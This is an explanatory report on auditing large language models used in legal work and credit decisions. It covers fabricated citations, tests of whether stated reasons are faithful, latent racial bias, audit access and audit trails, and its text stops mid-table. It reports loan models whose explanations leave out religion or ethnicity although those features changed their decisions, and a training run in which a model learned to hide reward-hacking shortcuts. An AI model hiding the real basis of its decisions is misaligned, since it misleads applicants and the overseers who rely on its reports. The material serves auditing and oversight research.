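In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, the faulty citations were in a government policy. In June 2026 the US health department, HHS, changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. It required programmes to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works, and its funding notices cited seven articles in support. A lawyer for the organisations that sued said in a sworn statement that five of the seven could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those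 of real articles in different journals.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the real articles did not support the department's claims either. The department cited one of them on teenagers' decisions about sex, but the article was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. Crosscheck goes too far in writing that five of the footnotes were not real, because three of them seem to be garbled references to real work. Anyone correcting the notices could repair such a reference by correcting the journal's name, but the claim would still lack support.

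The law reserves most of the programme's money for methods that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, so the department needed good evidence. On 19 August 2026, Judge Cooper (2026) barred the department from applying the new policy until a final ruling. The judge called the faulty references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but did not find that anyone at the department had used AI. The judge also based the order on other faults, such as vague conditions and unexplained policy changes.

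In England, a senior prosecutor relied on a precedent that did not exist, and two High Court judges called the explanation for the error "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes the Guardian as understanding that the reference came from an AI-generated answer in an internet search. If so, banning chatbots would not have prevented the error, because search engines now show generated answers above their results.

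South Africa's government withdrew a draft national policy on AI in 2026 after journalists found references in it to articles that did not exist.

A fabricated citation does not by itself show that a lawyer used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer admitted that they did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI failures nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident. The lawyer's denial does not rule out AI, but the cause should be recorded as unknown.

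| Incident | What was wrong | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| US health department, 2026 | Five of seven references did not lead to the cited articles | The judge's inference from the kind of errors |
| English prosecutor, 2026 | The precedent did not exist | A newspaper's understanding |
| *State v. Smith*, Nebraska, 2026 | Two precedents did not exist | None established; the lawyer denied it |
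| English assault case, 2026 | A police officer had a model write a victim's statement | The officer's instructions to the model |

The last case comes from a search of published judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) relays the Guardian's account. An officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement, to achieve the highest sentence. The use of AI is well established in this case, although no citation was false. The statement purported to be a personal account of harm, but the officer had told the model what effect it should have.

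### What the counts include and omit

The most widely used count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in November 2026. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) gave a figure of 712 at the end of 2025. Most of the people responsible were not lawyers. In June 2026, UNC Law Library reported that about 60% of American cases involved people representing themselves.

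Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits false citations that nobody noticed, those that an opponent pointed out but the court ignored, and those in letters, contracts and advice that never reached a court. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to search.

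In most entries, Charlotin infers that AI was used. Of the 50 most recent cases in a January 2026 version of the database, 44 list the AI tool as "Implied", three list it as unidentified, and three name a product. The inference may usually be right, since a person is unlikely to invent a plausible case with a volume and page number by mistake. But too few entries name a product to show which models cause the most problems.

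It also over-represents the errors that are easiest to catch. Of the same 50 cases, 47 involved fabricated material and only 17 involved a misrepresented source. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) likewise found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error in the database. Judges and opponents notice a missing case as soon as they look for it, but they have to read a real one to see that it does not support the argument. The ratio in the database is therefore a poor guide to the ratio in lawyers' drafts.

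The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools, which is plausible, but part of it may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, 1,390 cases date from 2026 and the remaining 944 are older. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older ones later, and the counts for recent quarters may also grow.

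British counts vary with the definition, area and period used. The Bureau found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, while Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 across the whole UK by including both suspected and confirmed cases, as well as cases from earlier years. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. None of these totals gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI, so a law firm can't use them to tell how often its own product will fail.

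### Checking every citation and a sample of claims

The firm can find out by checking the product's work. For each citation in a memo or brief, a checker should:

1. Look up the source in a database outside the model. If the model says that a case exists, that is only more generated text.
2. Compare the author, title, date, journal or court, and page. This step would have caught the three garbled references in the American funding notices.
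3. Search the source for any quoted words.
4. Read the relevant passage and record whether it supports the claim fully, supports it partly, contradicts it, does not address it, or does not apply to these facts.
5. Check that the law was in force on the relevant date and that no later court has overturned the judgment.

To find what the memo leaves out, someone who has not read it should research the question separately and list the exceptions and opposing judgments that a good memo would mention. This is expensive, so a firm may do it for a sample of memos and for every case with a short deadline or a lot at stake.

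Many claims have no citation. The checker should verify every uncited claim that could change what the client does, such as deadlines, sums of money and conditions for eligibility. Taranukhin and Shwartz use a similar test to decide which claims need legal authority. A random sample of the rest is enough to estimate how often the model errs, but not to show that a particular memo has no errors. If a memo contains 40 claims and two are false, the probability that a random sample of ten misses both is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or 56%.

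Sampling is more useful for judging the model over many memos. If checkers find no errors in n independent claims, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 claims. Because errors cluster within answers, each claim should come from a different answer. Even then, if each answer contains 18 claims, a 1% error rate could mean that 17% of answers contain an error. The firm should therefore also check some answers completely. If it finds no errors in 60 of them, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of answers contain one.

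Another LLM can do the first round of this work cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that experts confirm its labels on high-risk claims. Before relying on such a checker, the firm can plant errors of all four grades in correct memos and count how many the checker finds. If it catches 49 of 50 invented cases but only 20 of 50 omitted exceptions, the firm can leave invented cases to the software and have its lawyers check for omitted exceptions.

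## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When a bank refuses a loan on an LLM's advice, it can copy the model's explanation into its letter to the applicant. Every figure in that explanation may be correct even if the stated reason had no effect on the recommendation, so checking facts and sources does not reveal the problem. The assessor has to change the stated reason and see whether the recommendation changes.

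### The legal duty to give reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal or tell them how to ask for those reasons. Under the regulation, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's long-standing commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The right to reasons is in the statute, so the CFPB could not remove it when it changed the rules on unequal effect in 2026.

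In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. An Austrian case tested what this means. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post about the case, notes that the customer's credit score was in fact good.

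The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer could demand a description of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

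A plausible explanation written by a model meets this standard only if it describes what the model actually did. The court's suggestion about different data is useful because a bank can change the data in a file and resubmit it even if nobody can explain the model's internal computations.

The GDPR right covers automated decisions, including credit scores that a lender relies on heavily. Under the AI Act, people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final decision. The 2026 amendments postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, so a bank should check whether the AI Act right already applies to it.

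Many public bodies have similar duties. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and US federal agencies must usually give brief reasons when they deny a request. English law has no general duty of this kind, but particular statutes and the courts' rules on fairness often require reasons. The reasons also have to be genuine. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived.

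These duties fall on the institution, so it must give the reasons it actually decided on. If an underwriter studies a file and refuses the loan because of the applicant's debts, "your debts are too high" is the true reason, whatever influenced the model. But if the underwriter accepts the model's recommendation after a glance, whatever influenced the model also decided the case, and the bank has to find out what that was.

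### Changing the stated reason

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and these steps can affect the decision. But the model also draws on the whole application, and it need not write down every feature that influences the result. Researchers call an explanation *unfaithful* if it does not reflect how the model reached its decision. An *unstated factor* is a feature of the input that changes the decision but is not among the reasons the model gives.

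Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's debt payments take up 41% of income. The bank submits several versions of the file 20 times each:

| Version of the file | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Debt payments lowered to 25% of income | 17 |
| Spelling mistakes in the applicant's letter corrected | 5 |

Lowering the debts made almost no difference, but correcting the spelling usually turned the refusal into an approval. Spelling affected the decision but was not given as a reason, so the bank cannot truthfully write that the debts caused the refusal.

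Sometimes a reason is real even though removing it doesn't change the decision. If the applicant's debts and credit score are each bad enough to justify a refusal, improving only one of them still leads to a refusal. The bank therefore has to test the effect of improving the stated reasons together as well as separately. It also has to work out which features to change, and these may include ones that few assessors would try first, such as spelling.

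### Searching for unstated factors

*Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, describes a way to automate this search. It needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send requests to a model and read its answers. For loans, it works like this:

1. One LLM reads 30 varied applications and proposes features that might sway a biased loan officer. It does not see the tested model's answers.
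2. A second LLM writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one with the feature removed or reversed.
3. A third LLM checks a sample of these pairs for other differences. The researchers drop the feature unless at least 75% of the sampled pairs pass.
4. The tested model decides on both versions and explains each decision. The researchers drop any feature that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications, or in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.
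5. McNemar's test shows which of the remaining features shift decisions in one direction. The researchers correct the threshold for the number of features tested.

The check in the third step matters because many features are hard to change alone. In a similar test on hiring, the researchers excluded the prestige of an applicant's school because the software, when changing it, had also replaced a bachelor's degree with a two-year qualification, so any effect could have come from the lower degree.

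The tests covered seven models from 2025 and used up to 2,500 invented loan applications. For Claude Sonnet 4, the search began with 152 features. The model routinely cited 68 of them as reasons and cited another 59 in the discordant pairs. A further 22 showed no clear effect. The remaining three were two versions of ethnicity and one of religion.

The table shows some of the unstated factors they found across the models:

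| Model | Change to the application | Change in approvals (percentage points) | How often the model cited the feature when its decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion instead of majority religion | +3.7 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity instead of majority ethnicity | +6.0 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Formal instead of casual language | +4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English instead of frequent errors | +3.5 | 1.0% |

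In the religion test, the two versions differed only in one sentence about the applicant's faith. In one pair, Claude's stated reason for refusing the first version was that the applicant's debts were too high for the income. Its stated reason for approving the second was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

Another pair involved a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 who wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, Claude refused the loan and wrote that the income was implausible for the job and might indicate fraud. When it described the same janitor as African American, Claude approved the loan and wrote that the income was strong. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable, because the income looks odd for a janitor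 but would be enough to repay the loan.

The effect of religion on approvals is fairly well established, but its size is not. Arcuschin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points, which is wider than necessary because their method ignores the pairing. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions, but this figure is harder to interpret. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and submitted each version once, so some decisions changed by chance, and a model has no reason to cite religion in those cases. If half of the changes were due to chance and Claude cited religion only in the other half, it cited religion in 24.8% of the decisions that religion changed and still failed to mention it in about three-quarters of them.

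"Bias" in this sense covers any systematic effect, fair or unfair. A preference for formal language is not unlawful in itself, but it could disadvantage applicants with less schooling, and a preference for flawless English could disadvantage immigrants. A bank that finds such a factor then has to check whether it predicts repayment and whom it affects.

### How much the search can miss

To check the method, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed it to favour or reject applicants with a certain feature, and either to hide this in its explanations or to state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly identified whether each one helped or hurt applicants. It also correctly excluded all 40 openly stated biases. It missed six hidden ones because the software that reads the explanations mistook related words for an admission of the bias.

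A single search can miss a factor by chance. Five searches of Gemma 3 12B on the loan task all found a preference for women, and four found one for good English, but only two found a preference for ethnic minorities. A bank should therefore repeat the search and add features of its own, such as the branch where the customer applied.

Dropping every feature that a model cites leaves a larger gap in the search. In the university admissions test, 67.5% of ordinary answers from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1, so the search dropped race for Grok. But a bank that refuses someone because of race breaks the law whether or not its model's explanation mentions race. The software also sometimes counted a feature as cited when Grok's answer described it as irrelevant to a loan. If that feature changed the decision anyway, the explanation was falsely reassuring, which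 is worse than leaving the feature out. The bank therefore has to test protected attributes with matched pairs, whatever the explanations mention.

Training a model to reason at length did not make it disclose more of these factors. QwQ-32B had this training, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, built from the same base model, did not. Each cited about 97% of the features that significantly affected its loan decisions and left three unstated. The rate is high partly because many of the features are ordinary grounds for a loan decision, which models discuss anyway.

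Chua and Evans had earlier found more encouraging results. When they planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed answer, reasoning models acknowledged its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that models can recognise and report an explicit hint more easily than an association absorbed in training. If so, a supplier's good score on planted hints is weak evidence that its model would disclose the effect of an applicant's religion.

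### Removing the words without removing the behaviour

A supplier might try to correct a model by penalising bad reasons in its written reasoning. Google saw the risk of doing this in a small training run that it did not use for any released model. The model sometimes earned a good score without properly doing the task, and the training penalised signs of these shortcuts in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

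*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, using the example of a run that did apply such a penalty. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

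A bank could make a similar mistake by telling its model never to mention religion, or by discarding every explanation that does. Google's run did not involve loans, and an instruction may work differently from a penalty in training, so the size of the effect could be quite different. But if the explanations no longer mention religion after such a change, that is not evidence that the decisions are fairer, so the bank has to run the matched pairs again to check.

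### A racial difference inside a model with equal approvals

Matched-pair tests and written explanations both rely on a model's output. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal computations, researchers can also look for differences that don't appear in its answers. Tripathy and Buckmann did this with Gemma 3 12B, the model that approved mortgage applications at almost the same rate under Black and White names across their 1,500 matched pairs.

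Gemma processes text in 48 successive layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. By the last token of the application, just before the decision, these numbers carry information from the whole file. Tripathy and Buckmann took the activations at that point, subtracted those for the White name from those for the Black name, and averaged the result over all the pairs:

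μ = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ,Black − hᵢ,White),

where h is the list of activations in a given layer and N is the number of pairs. Because only the names differ, μ captures their average effect.

The size of the difference μ grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal and suppresses it at the end. But μ was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so much of its growth came from larger activations overall rather than from amplification of the racial signal in particular.

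An internal difference might have no bearing on the decision. To find out, the researchers used *activation steering*, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations while it works and observing how its output changes. They replaced h with

h + α × μ

to push an application towards the average for Black names, and subtracted α × μ to push it towards the average for White names. The strength α went up to 40. They did this for 100 pairs, of which Gemma had approved 32 applications under White names and 31 under Black names.

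| Original decision | Direction of the push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under a White name | Towards Black names | At full strength, almost all became refusals |
| Approved under a Black name | Towards White names | Few changed |
| Refused under a White name | Towards Black names | Few changed |
| Refused under a Black name | Towards White names | Few changed |

The reversals occurred when the researchers changed layers 18 to 24, and changing later layers had little effect. The push towards White names did not produce many refusals, as it should have if large changes alone disrupted the model enough to cause them, so the direction of the push seems to matter.

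It is less clear why the push towards White names did not turn refusals into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann think that training taught the model to suppress the signal unevenly. Another possibility is that many refused applicants had credit too poor for a push of this size to change the decision, while the approved ones were closer to the borderline. Comparing approved and refused applications at equal distances from the borderline would help distinguish these explanations.

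Steering had different effects in other models, so the result also does not show that LLMs in general hide a bias against Black applicants. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best in later layers. It also worked best on applications with Black names, the reverse of Gemma's pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable reversals, because the model stopped giving coherent answers at the layers where steering had an effect.

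### The placebo test and the search for a race feature

Any two names differ in spelling and sound, so μ might reflect the names rather than race. As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann paired names from the same racial group. The average internal difference for these pairs was much smaller and reversed far fewer approvals. This supports their view that race matters, although names can also suggest class or neighbourhood.

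The comparison isn't quite fair, because multiplying the smaller placebo difference by the same α gives a weaker push. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report scaling the placebo difference up to the same size, which would show whether its direction, and not just its size, explains the weaker effect.

The same question of size affects another of their tests. When they added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late layers still carry information relevant to the decision, not just noise. That seems right, but the difference from layer 46 was also larger to begin with, which may explain why it needed less multiplication.

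Tripathy and Buckmann then tried to locate the racial signal in the model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea, such as a place or a profession. They searched four layers for features that were more active for one group's names, after allowing for credit score, income and the other facts in the file. None of the features that differed most between groups had a recognisable connection to race.

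The signal may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too coarse to isolate it. Either way, an auditor who finds no "race feature" in a model cannot conclude that race has no influence. Steering detected something that the search for single features missed, but it didn't provide a reason that a bank could give an applicant.

### Whether a latent difference counts as bias

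A *latent bias* is an internal difference between groups that could change decisions but does not in normal use. It does not make the advice biased. Discrimination law likewise mostly concerns how institutions treat people, and an underwriter who knows a stereotype but never acts on it has not discriminated against anyone.

A model may also need the information for legitimate tasks, such as answering a question about the history of American surnames, some of which are more common among Black families. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that removing it could make models less useful. The steering was also far outside normal use. At layer 24 the names changed the activations by about 1%, so steering at a strength of 40 changed them by roughly 40%.

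Still, "normal use" covers only the files and instructions that someone has tested. A bank may later rewrite its prompt, accept a new kind of applicant or receive an updated model from its supplier, and a difference that had no effect before could then affect the model's decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann found that changing the prompt or retraining the model slightly could make the bias appear in Gemma's decisions.

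A latent difference is best treated as a risk, and as bias once it changes decisions under conditions the bank could realistically face. The Gemma result would then be a reason to test several plausible prompts and repeat the matched pairs after every change, but not to reject the model outright. Claude Sonnet 4's response to religion is more serious, even though the effect is only a few percentage points, because it appeared in decisions that nobody had tampered with.

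Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require suppliers to show that steering with differences in race, sex or age does not systematically change outcomes. The rule would need to fix the steering strength, because a model might pass at α = 1 and fail at α = 40. One option is to set the strength to match the largest internal difference that real names produce, and to compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Only someone with access to the model's weights can run this test, so a bank that uses a model through a supplier's service would have to rely on the supplier or an outside auditor.

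## Getting access, documents and records

A bank that uses a model through a supplier's service normally sees only the model's answers. What else the bank should ask for depends on why the model is opaque. For example, training documents do not make the answers less random, and if nobody recorded which version of the model assessed a past application, an expert cannot find out later.

### Five sources of opacity

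| Source | Example | What the assessor can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | The supplier will not share its own bias tests | The results under a confidentiality agreement, or an outside auditor who may see them |
| Complexity of the model | Even the supplier's engineers cannot explain one refusal | Permission to change facts in a file and resubmit it, and internal tests by a specialist |
| The buyer's lack of expertise | Nobody at the bank can judge a 200-page technical report | A plain account of each test, including what would have counted as failure |
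| Random variation | The same file gets an approval on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday | The temperature setting, and enough requests to submit each file many times |
| Silent changes of version | The supplier replaces the model but keeps its name | A fixed version number, notice of changes, and a period when both versions run |

Suppliers can use a model's complexity as an excuse for secrecy. Even if nobody can fully explain the model, that is no reason to withhold a test report. The assessor should therefore ask for a list of existing documents before asking anyone to explain the model.

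Random variation is harder to handle in free text than in approvals and refusals, because two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method in which the assessor submits the original request many times, then submits a version with one word changed many times. Software scores how similar the original answers are to one another and to the new ones. If the two sets of scores differ by more than chance would explain, the change of word affected the advice. The method could show, for example, that legal advice depends on a client's name. But similarity software may treat "you have 14 days" and "you have 28 days" as nearly the same answer, so the assessor still has to compare deadlines and sums directly.

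A bank can check for unannounced changes to a supplier's system by resubmitting the same set of files every week. Suppose 10 of 500 decisions normally differ between two runs. If 40 differ one week, the supplier has probably changed something. A steady result is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update may affect only a kind of file that the set lacks.

### What each level of access can answer

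Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's answers. They described "grey-box" access, which falls between black-box and white-box access and gives auditors some internal information, such as the probability of each token. They also described "outside-the-box" access to documents about how the developer built and tested the model.

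| Question | Black-box access | White-box access | Development documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat matched applicants differently? | Yes, by testing | Yes, by testing | Only if the developer tested for it |
| Could an unusual request bring out a hidden fault? | By trial and error | Often with a more efficient search | They may show where to look |
| Could slight retraining bring out a bias? | No | Yes | They may show where to look |
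| Does a separate filter block some requests? | Hard to tell | Yes, if access includes the filter | Yes, if they describe it |
| Did the training text contain the same inequality? | No | No | Yes, if they include the text |

Their main argument is that a limited number of requests can reveal a fault but not prove that none exists. They give sycophancy as an example. If no program could tell from a model's internal activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adapting its answers to that claim. This would be stronger evidence than any number of reassuring answers. Such a result may be rare in practice, since even applicants' names left traces inside the three models that Tripathy and Buckmann examined, though a trace does not prove bias.

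*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access provides evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any type of model and carries fewer security risks. The claim that its results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice is too strong, because a model may recognise the test, or the supplier may give auditors a different version.

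The two positions are compatible. To learn how often a mortgage model treats matched applicants differently, a bank needs many realistic files and black-box access. It needs more access to search for rare failures or to find out where a bias came from. If it runs a downloadable model such as Gemma, it already has white-box access, though it seldom has the training data.

### Suppliers' objections

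Suppliers object that an auditor could leak trade secrets, and that stolen weights could help people misuse the model. Both risks are real, but Casper and colleagues list several ways to reduce them:

- The auditor can send an analysis to run on the supplier's servers and receive only the results. Some results could still allow someone to reconstruct the weights, so the supplier needs a way to contest particular requests.
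- The auditor can work at the supplier's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors.
- Contracts and laws can impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They also criticise Google for claiming, while lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better checks than access to source code. Google may have been right about source code, since an LLM's weights hold most of what it has learned, but that doesn't justify withholding weights, training data or test results.

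Secrecy also doesn't have to prevent all scrutiny, because a regulator or court can examine the disputed material, as the ruling in the Austrian credit case requires.

### Internal evidence from the wrong case

More access also gives auditors more material to misread. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (July 2026), Yoo had a small LLM, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Some reports drew on notes about the passage, and others on internal evidence, meaning software-generated descriptions of the activations inside another model, Gemma 2 2B. As a control, Yoo gave the LLM internal evidence from a different passage without flagging the mismatch.

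The experiment produced 600 reports under ten conditions. Human reviewers scored the 240 reports from four of these conditions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
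| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports cited an average of 10.13 items when they had the right internal evidence, 9.65 when they had the wrong evidence, and 3.87 when they were based on notes. A long list of citations was therefore no sign of quality. In the control condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for correctness even though they misused another passage's evidence, and only three of those 39 included a warning that their evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions were plausible would probably have accepted most of these reports.

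The LLM could reach those conclusions from the passage alone, so the experiment does not show that internal evidence is useless for questions about a model's own behaviour. Yoo also did not test human auditors, who might have noticed the swap. The combined package scored highest for usefulness, but it held about seven times as many items as the notes alone, so it is unclear what raised the score.

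A bank can use the control condition to check an auditor by adding a few pages about another model to the evidence and seeing whether the auditor objects.

### Auditing with fewer requests

Suppliers charge for requests and may limit their number, which makes repeated audits expensive. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of requests an audit needs by using earlier answers to choose the next ones. The auditor trains two small stand-in models to reproduce the answers so far, adjusting one to show the largest gap between groups that still fits those answers and the other to show the smallest. The difference between the two estimates measures the remaining uncertainty. The auditor then submits the files on which the stand-ins differ most, and repeats the process until the estimates are close.

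The researchers measured the gap between groups in AUROC, a measure of how reliably the model scores positive cases above negative ones. On a model with a planted bias, their method needed 144 requests to bring the average error below 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, asked to identify people's professions from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748.

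With a looser target of 0.05, the numbers for GPT-4.1-mini were 148 and 212. That target means little because the true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who sent no requests and reported "no gap" would also have met it.

The method reduces the number of requests but not the amount of data needed. Hartmann and colleagues started with about 50,000 texts in each test and knew the correct answer and the group for every one. A lender would lack some of those answers, because it does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The method also needs a numerical score, so it would not work unchanged on a model that answers only "approve" or "refuse".

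### Auditors who share results

Several lenders could instead pool their results. They need not exchange confidential applications, because the gap in approval rates depends only on four counts from each auditor:

gap = (total approvals in group A / total applications in group A) − (total approvals in group B / total applications in group B).

In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) show why pooling helps. They simulated 20 auditors who tested whether an LLM flagged comments about one religion as toxic more often than comments about another. The middle 90% of the auditors' separate estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1 when their comments differed greatly, but only 0.14 when their comments were similar.

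Shared counts are also easy to falsify. Suppose honest auditors find that a model approves 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. One auditor who colludes with the supplier then reports another 1,000 applicants from group B, all approved. Group B's approval rate rises to 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%, the same as group A's. In one of the simulations, two colluders among 22 auditors made a true gap of −0.23 appear to fall within the range that counted as fair.

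As a defence, the October 2026 study divides the audit into rounds and fixes the number of requests per round, so no auditor can dominate the total with one very large report. Each auditor also compares the others' new counts with their earlier ones and gives less weight to inconsistent reports. An honest auditor's results stay fairly steady, while a colluder has to keep adjusting the numbers to cancel everyone else's. With this defence, very unfair and moderately unfair models never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors colluded. Nearly fair models were the hardest to judge, because a small false shift can change the verdict.

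Biswas and colleagues assume that the colluders do not cooperate with one another, which seems optimistic if the same supplier recruited them. They also assume that the supplier cannot tell audit requests from ordinary ones. If the lenders trust a regulator, it could inspect a random sample of each auditor's files in confidence and resubmit them.

### Reconstructing one piece of advice a year later

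*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended an unsuitable product. The bank has to find out which version was running, what instructions it had been given, and who had approved it. In many organisations this information is scattered across software logs, settings files and emails.

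An *audit trail* keeps it in one chronological record. For a single piece of advice, the record should contain:

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, exact version, and any further training by the bank |
| Instructions and settings | The full prompt, temperature, filters and search settings |
| Input | The application or question exactly as the model received it |
| Documents retrieved | The passages supplied to the model, with their dates and versions |
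| Output | The complete answer, including any stated reasoning |
| Human edits | What a person changed, when, and the final decision |
| Approval | Who allowed this version into use, for what purpose, and on what test results |

The record must also show whether each item is complete. If software cut a bank statement after page 20, a perfect copy of those 20 pages could mislead an investigator who took it for the whole statement. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes this problem in a register of 3,413 web addresses. The register's operator had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of their content, and 74 of those readings had stopped exactly at the software's size limit.

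To make tampering visible, Ojewale and colleagues give each record a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The hash also depends on the previous record:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If someone edits record 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from record 50 onwards, so the bank should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. Suppliers can also use signed hashes to commit to a secret document without revealing it. If a court later orders disclosure, the hash shows whether the supplier has produced the same document.

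A hash cannot restore lost text, so the bank also has to store the full prompt and answer securely. Applications contain sensitive data, and privacy law limits how long the bank may keep them. But deleting everything after a year would be risky in the US, where borrowers have up to five years to sue under the credit statute.

Even with a complete record, the bank may be unable to rerun the request because the model may no longer be available, as Facchini found. The bank should ask the supplier to keep retired versions available for investigations. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes, so without the retired version the bank can show what the model advised but cannot test why.

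### Who appoints and pays the auditor

A supplier that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one that reports bad news. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3. They designed the grades for AI agents, but two of their three scales apply equally well to a model that gives advice:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What kind of records the auditor relies on |
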